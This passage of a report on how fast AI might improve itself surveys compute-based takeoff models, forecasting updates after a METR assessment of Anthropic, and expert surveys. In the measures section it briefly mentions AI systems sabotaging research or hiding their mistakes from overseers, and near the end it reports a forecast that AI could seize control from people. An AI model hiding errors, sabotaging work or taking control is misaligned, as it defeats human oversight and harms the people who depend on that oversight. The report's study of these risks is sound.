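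The pace of AI progress has risen sharply before without much help from AI. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. At that time, Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code. A near-doubling of the pace is therefore weak evidence that AI caused it, and the case that AI is responsible this time relies heavily on material that Anthropic redacted.

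Ramez Naam, a technology writer, made a sceptical case in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), published before METR's assessment. He reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, which would be surprising if AI systems were rapidly becoming better researchers. Flat results fit better with METR's finding that people still lead most of the research at Anthropic. An assistant that makes experts much faster can speed up a laboratory even if it is no better than its predecessor at working alone. But if Naam is right about OpenAI, the gains from assistance would eventually run out unless agents also got better at research itself.

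### Better measures

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures that laboratories, governments and outside researchers could track. They argue that no single measure is reliable but that several together can make up for one another's weaknesses. These are some of the most relevant:

| Measure | What it could show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | Whether algorithms are improving faster | May require training and testing new models |
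| Results of people, AI and mixed teams on the same research tasks | Whether people still improve the work | Expensive, and depends on how skilled the people are |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether they are moving from coding to checking | Privacy |
| Computing power as a share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labour | Laboratories would have to disclose their spending |
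| Defects in AI's work at each level of human review | Whether checking keeps up with output | Someone has to label and track the work |
| Attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Whether the work needs more supervision | Laboratories must agree on what counts |

The last two affect whether a laboratory can use the speed safely, though they don't measure speed themselves. Anthropic has found that human code review has become a bottleneck. It could remove the bottleneck by reviewing less, but more defects would then get through even as its output figures improved.

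Chan and colleagues also want laboratories to compare safety research with capabilities research. Safety research may be harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure, particularly if an AI system hides its mistakes. Anthropic reported that in one week in July 2026, it used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development on safety work, and about 12% of the portion used for AI-driven research.

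Chan and colleagues suggest that laboratories report commercially sensitive measures confidentially to governments, which could publish industry-wide totals. These totals could show the public whether AI research was speeding up without revealing how any one company had done it.

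## How fast a takeoff do the forecasting models predict?

The best-known forecasting models mostly predict a takeoff lasting from several months to a few years. We can't compare their results directly, because they cover different periods. One model estimates the time until AI can do all cognitive work, another estimates how much progress would follow once AI does all AI research, and a third covers the period from automated coding to superintelligence. All three rely on guesses for inputs that nobody has measured. The pace of progress in late 2026 surprised the forecasters who maintain the newest model.

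### Davidson's model of 2023

Davidson's model estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. The estimate depends on how much more effective compute it takes to train the more capable system, and on how fast effective compute grows. In the summary that Open Philanthropy published, his best guess is that the more capable system needs 10,000 times as much effective compute, but he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

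The speed is the growth of effective compute in the largest training run:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × computing power per dollar × dollars spent.

Davidson reached his estimate in four steps:

1. He first assumed that nobody uses AI to speed anything up. Effective compute then grows about fivefold a year, slowing to 2.5-fold once developers can't devote a larger share of the world's AI chips to one run. On average it grows about threefold a year, so a 10,000-fold gap takes eight years to cross.
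2. A more careful model of human investment includes further bottlenecks, which lengthen the takeoff to 12 years.
3. He then let AI do a growing share of the work in software research, chip research and the wider economy. This shortens the takeoff to five years.
4. Finally, he ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges he considered plausible. The median takeoff was 2.9 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5.

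The median in step 4 is under five years partly because a very large gap is impossible if AGI is easy to train. In some runs, AI research is also easier to automate than other work, so AI is already speeding up research when the takeoff begins.

The forecast depends most on the size of the gap. At the average speed in step 1, a 100-fold gap would take four years to cross and a million-fold gap would take 12. Davidson had only weak evidence for his estimate of the gap, from biology and from earlier AI systems. The model leaves out shortages of training data and delays in deployment. His personal forecast had nearly the same median, three years, but a wider range, with a 10% chance of less than 0.3 years and a 10% chance of more than 20.

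Davidson's model gave a median date of 2043 for AGI, which now looks late. The forecasting group AI Futures Project reports in *AI Futures Model* (2025) that computing power and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson expected, and that with newer data his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. This is evidence about when AGI might arrive, but it doesn't test the predicted three-year takeoff.

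### Davidson and Houlden's model of 2025

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden later examined what would happen after AI had taken over all AI research. In their scenario, a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. The company gets no more chips, and nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe.

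The model has four uncertain inputs:

| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to research | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates | 11 years |
| Doublings of the pace for each doubling of research labour | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |

"Software" here includes everything that improves AI except extra computing power. Davidson and Houlden assume that it has recently doubled in quality every three months and that it accounts for half of AI progress. One year of overall progress is therefore worth two years of software progress, or eight doublings. Using the median inputs, a single run goes as follows:

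1. The initial speed-up is 8, so the first doubling takes three-eighths of a month, or about 11 days.
2. To get the length of the next doubling, the model multiplies the last one by 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)), where *r* is the returns to research and *p* is the input in the last row. With *r* at 1.2 and *p* at 0.3, this is about 0.97, so the second doubling takes 3% less time.
3. The model then lowers *r*, because improvements get harder to find as software approaches its limits. Eleven years of progress is 88 doublings, so *r* falls by 1.2/88, or about 0.014, with each one.
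4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat. After 15 doublings, which take less than five months, *r* falls below 1. A doubling then takes about eight and a half days, and later ones take longer and longer.
5. By the end of the year, software has doubled about 35 times. At eight doublings per year of overall progress, this is equivalent to about 4.4 years.

Changing one input at a time shows how much the result depends on the first two:

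| Initial speed-up | Returns to research | Years of progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| 32 | 1.2 | 6.7 |
| 8 | 2.4 | about 10 |

With all four inputs drawn at random, the model gives a 57% chance of at least three years of progress within one year, and an 18% chance of at least ten. The chances of the same progress within four months are 41% and 12%, respectively. Roughly three years passed between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden warn readers to trust at most the first digit of these probabilities.

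The median estimate of 1.2 for returns involves a lot of judgement. Davidson and Houlden started from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They doubled it because better training also makes each AI researcher more capable, then raised it to about 4 to allow for improvements made after initial training. They lowered it to 3 because the supply of computing power would stop growing, to 1.7 because some past algorithms worked only on larger hardware, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen over time. These adjustments moved the estimate between 1.2 and 4, and the outcome depends on whether it is above or below 1.

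The estimate of the initial speed-up has a similar weakness. Five researchers guessed how much faster AI progress would be with 900 times as much research labour, and their average answer implied that software would progress 10 times as fast. Other methods gave speed-ups of 15, 21 and 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be cautious. But the model assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and computing power. If the elasticity were 0.5, as in the earlier example where unlimited labour only doubled research effort, even a speed-up of 8 times would be impossible.

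The paper itself raises the objection that weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements. Its main conclusion was the same in a version of the model where AI takes over research gradually. The model is also conservative in leaving out the additional chips that an AI company would probably get during the year.

### The AI Futures Model

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario published by the AI Futures Project, describes AI automating coding and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. It became one of the most widely discussed forecasts of a fast takeoff. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

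In December 2025, the group replaced the models behind the scenario with the AI Futures Model, which simulates the leading AI company in three stages:

1. **Automated coding.** The company's computing power, staff and AI assistance determine how fast effective compute grows. The stage ends with an *automated coder*, a system so useful that the company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.
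2. **Automated research judgement.** AI now writes all the code, but people are still better at choosing experiments and learning from them, a skill that researchers call *research taste*. The stage ends with a *superhuman AI researcher*, which makes human researchers unnecessary.
3. **Superintelligence.** AI improves itself until it surpasses the best people by twice as much as they surpass the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

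In the first stage, the forecasters estimate how METR's time horizon grows with effective compute, then choose the horizon that an automated coder would need. These two estimates determine how much effective compute the company needs, and the simulation gives the date when the company reaches that amount. But nobody knows the right horizon. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, wondered whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether the coder would need a horizon of 100 years.

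In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) added two alternatives to extrapolating time horizons. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies programmers' productivity. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the method predicts an automated coder in May 2028.

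Research taste affects takeoff speed more than coding does. Once AI does all the coding, the company can't run many more experiments without more chips, but better taste gets more out of each experiment. The takeoff accelerates if taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. With the inputs that Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, chose in December 2025, taste improves too slowly for this in the median run. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of runs, the doublings get faster.

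Lifland's version gave a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year, and a 43% chance within three. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo expects a faster takeoff. According to a comment by the AI Futures Project, this is mainly because he thinks research taste improves faster as effective compute grows.

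### How the forecasts changed

The December 2025 model gave much later dates than the one behind *AI 2027*. With Lifland's median inputs, the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder, which is slightly more capable than an automated coder, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. New evidence explains only part of the change. About two of the five years came from lowering the estimated effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated. The old model had left out the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and a bug had inflated the help from intermediate systems. Updated estimates of other inputs, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the need for chips to run experiments each added about a year.

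During 2026, the forecasts moved in the opposite direction. These are the forecasters' median dates for an automated coder, including their adjustments to the model's results:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Late 2029 | No forecast | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | No forecast | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |

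The medians are very uncertain. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Since August, the group has also based all its forecasts on the assumption that neither governments nor companies deliberately slow development.

The April revision moved the dates for automated coding earlier after growth in METR's time horizons sped up. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon that he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The August revision made a very fast takeoff after automated coding less likely, because the model now includes the time a company needs to train a new system before it benefits from better software.

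METR's assessment of Anthropic led to a much larger revision in November. METR's figures imply that AI alone had raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times its previous pace. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, whereas Lifland's previous median was about 2030. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

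They reached these dates by several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend self-reported uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

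Most of these methods rely on evidence from Anthropic, so they are less independent than they look. The first three assume no further acceleration from automation, so they are cautious in that respect. When the forecasters also required the model to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May, its date moved later than February.

METR's range for the overall pace is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. If the true figure were 1.3 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to only about 1.24 times the old one. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so there would be much less reason to move any dates.

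Other forecasters reacted less strongly or attached more conditions. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls this a naive extrapolation. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also reports that Christiano, long the leading defender of a gradual takeoff, now expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI systems could take control from people within 6 to 12 months. These expectations are compatible with Christiano's earlier view that progress would be continuous.

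### Are the models more than formal guesses?

Critics object that a model with precise equations can make guesses look like measurements. The AI Futures Project admits that only some of its inputs come from data and the rest are intuitive, but replies that every forecast involves guesses, and that writing them down lets other people see which ones matter and replace them. This is a good defence of building such models, but a weaker one of the probabilities they produce, because the random runs vary the inputs but keep the same equations, which is where most of the errors found in the *AI 2027* model were.

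The writer titotal made the most detailed criticism of the original forecast in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). Among other things, titotal criticized the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. Under this assumption, if the first doubling takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, however short it is at the start.

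Suppose a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten working years. The accelerating curve reaches that level after 41 months when it starts from 15 minutes, and after 47 months when it starts from one second. A starting horizon 900 times shorter therefore delays the result by only six months. If every doubling took five months instead, the same difference would delay it by more than four years. With the accelerating curve, the forecast depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and very little on what AI systems can do now.

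The AI Futures Project defends an accelerating curve on theoretical grounds. If AI eventually outperforms people at tasks of every length, its time horizon must become infinite at some point, which can't happen if it keeps doubling at a steady rate. But this argument doesn't establish when the curve should start to bend upwards. The newer model lets users choose the curve's shape, which still affects the forecast. With Kokotajlo's inputs from December 2025, switching to steady doubling moved the predicted arrival of an automated coder back five years, to 2034. If horizons doubled every four months, as they seemed to have done recently, the predicted date was 2030 even without acceleration.

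A time horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It predicted 90% horizons of only hours or days on the same tasks. If both predictions are right, a forecaster could get almost any date by choosing different tasks and success rates.

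Uplift avoids part of this problem, because it is easier to say how productive programmers would be with an automated coder than to say what the coder's time horizon would be. But estimates of current uplift rely heavily on what employees believe. Kokotajlo was somewhat more confident because time horizons, revenue and uplift all gave him similar dates. However, he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

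In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that OpenAI's and Google's records of real work show AI completing much shorter tasks than METR's benchmark suggests. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied. This is a serious problem for any model that treats a time horizon as a measure of what AI can do at work.

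Naam's analysis uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company where METR found the acceleration. Anthropic had not published comparable figures. AI can also speed up people without completing longer tasks on its own, so Naam's evidence counts more against early dates for fully automated research than against METR's finding that research has already sped up.

### How have earlier forecasts fared?

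The scenario in *AI 2027* is specific enough to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that quantitative measures of progress had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August, the group's estimate of the pace was 70–90%.

The average combines very different results. A critic quoted by Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level, and that the 65% mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. Someone, apparently one of the scenario's authors, replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction. Revenue is evidence that customers find AI useful, but uplift matters more for this scenario because its takeoff depends on AI speeding up AI research.

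After METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI's effect on the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Earlier in the year, it had seemed far behind. The two results come from different kinds of estimate, and the newer one covers only one company, so neither reliably shows how accurate the scenario is as a whole.

The scenario's political predictions have done worse. It had China's government consolidating the country's AI projects and giving them priority for computing power by mid-2026. The forecasters say this doesn't seem to have happened, and that their biggest quantitative error was in predicting public attention to AI. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the same pattern in Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Its technical predictions, such as chatbots that reason in writing and then become agents, largely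 came true, but most of its political and cultural ones did not. This matters for takeoff speed because governments could slow development, which the models leave out.

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and Todd says his own forecasts were too. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Advances they predicted within six months generally took six to 18 months.

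Eighteen months is a short test, and it covers a period of unusually fast progress. Older forecasts have a mixed record. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg predicted it for the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project considers all three forecasts good compared with others made at the time, though Moravec's date was wrong and the other two can't be judged yet. None of these records tests a prediction of how fast AI would improve after it had automated research.

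### What do experts and forecasting platforms expect?

Most surveys measure when people expect AI to reach some level, not how quickly they expect it to improve around that time, so an early date is not a forecast of a fast takeoff. A person could expect AGI in 2028 followed by decades of gradual change, or AGI in 2050 and superintelligence a month later.

Even forecasts of arrival differ by decades:

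- The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median dates for AGI were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming that it arrives before 2100. The definition is demanding. AI must do better than 90% of professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.
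- In July 2026, users of the forecasting platform Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032.
- Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave about a 30% chance that by 2027 an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement, and about a 60% chance by the end of 2028. The Decoder reported his forecast in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (2026).

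Differences in definition explain some of this spread. Clark's milestone requires only that AI automate the work of an AI company, whereas the institute's requires it to surpass most lawyers, accountants and managers as well. Question wording also has a large effect. In a 2023 survey of AI academics that the AI Futures Project cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year gap must come from how respondents understood the two questions.

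Forecasts of speed are much rarer. In a pilot study that METR ran in 2025, experts gave a 20% chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. By November 2026, METR's central estimate was that Anthropic had already doubled its pace, which makes 8% look low. However, one company's doubling is well short of a threefold acceleration, and Epoch AI's scores for public models show no doubling.

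These forecasts also give much lower probabilities than the models do, but the two can be consistent, because Davidson and Houlden's 57% applies only once AI has fully automated AI research. Someone who accepts the 57% and sees a 30% chance of full automation by the end of 2028 would give about a 17% chance that it happens by then and is followed by a year in which AI makes three years of progress. If they saw only a 10% chance of full automation by then instead, the result would be about 6%. Most of the gap between the experts and the superforecasters could therefore come from disagreement about when AI will automate research, even if they agreed about what would happen afterwards.
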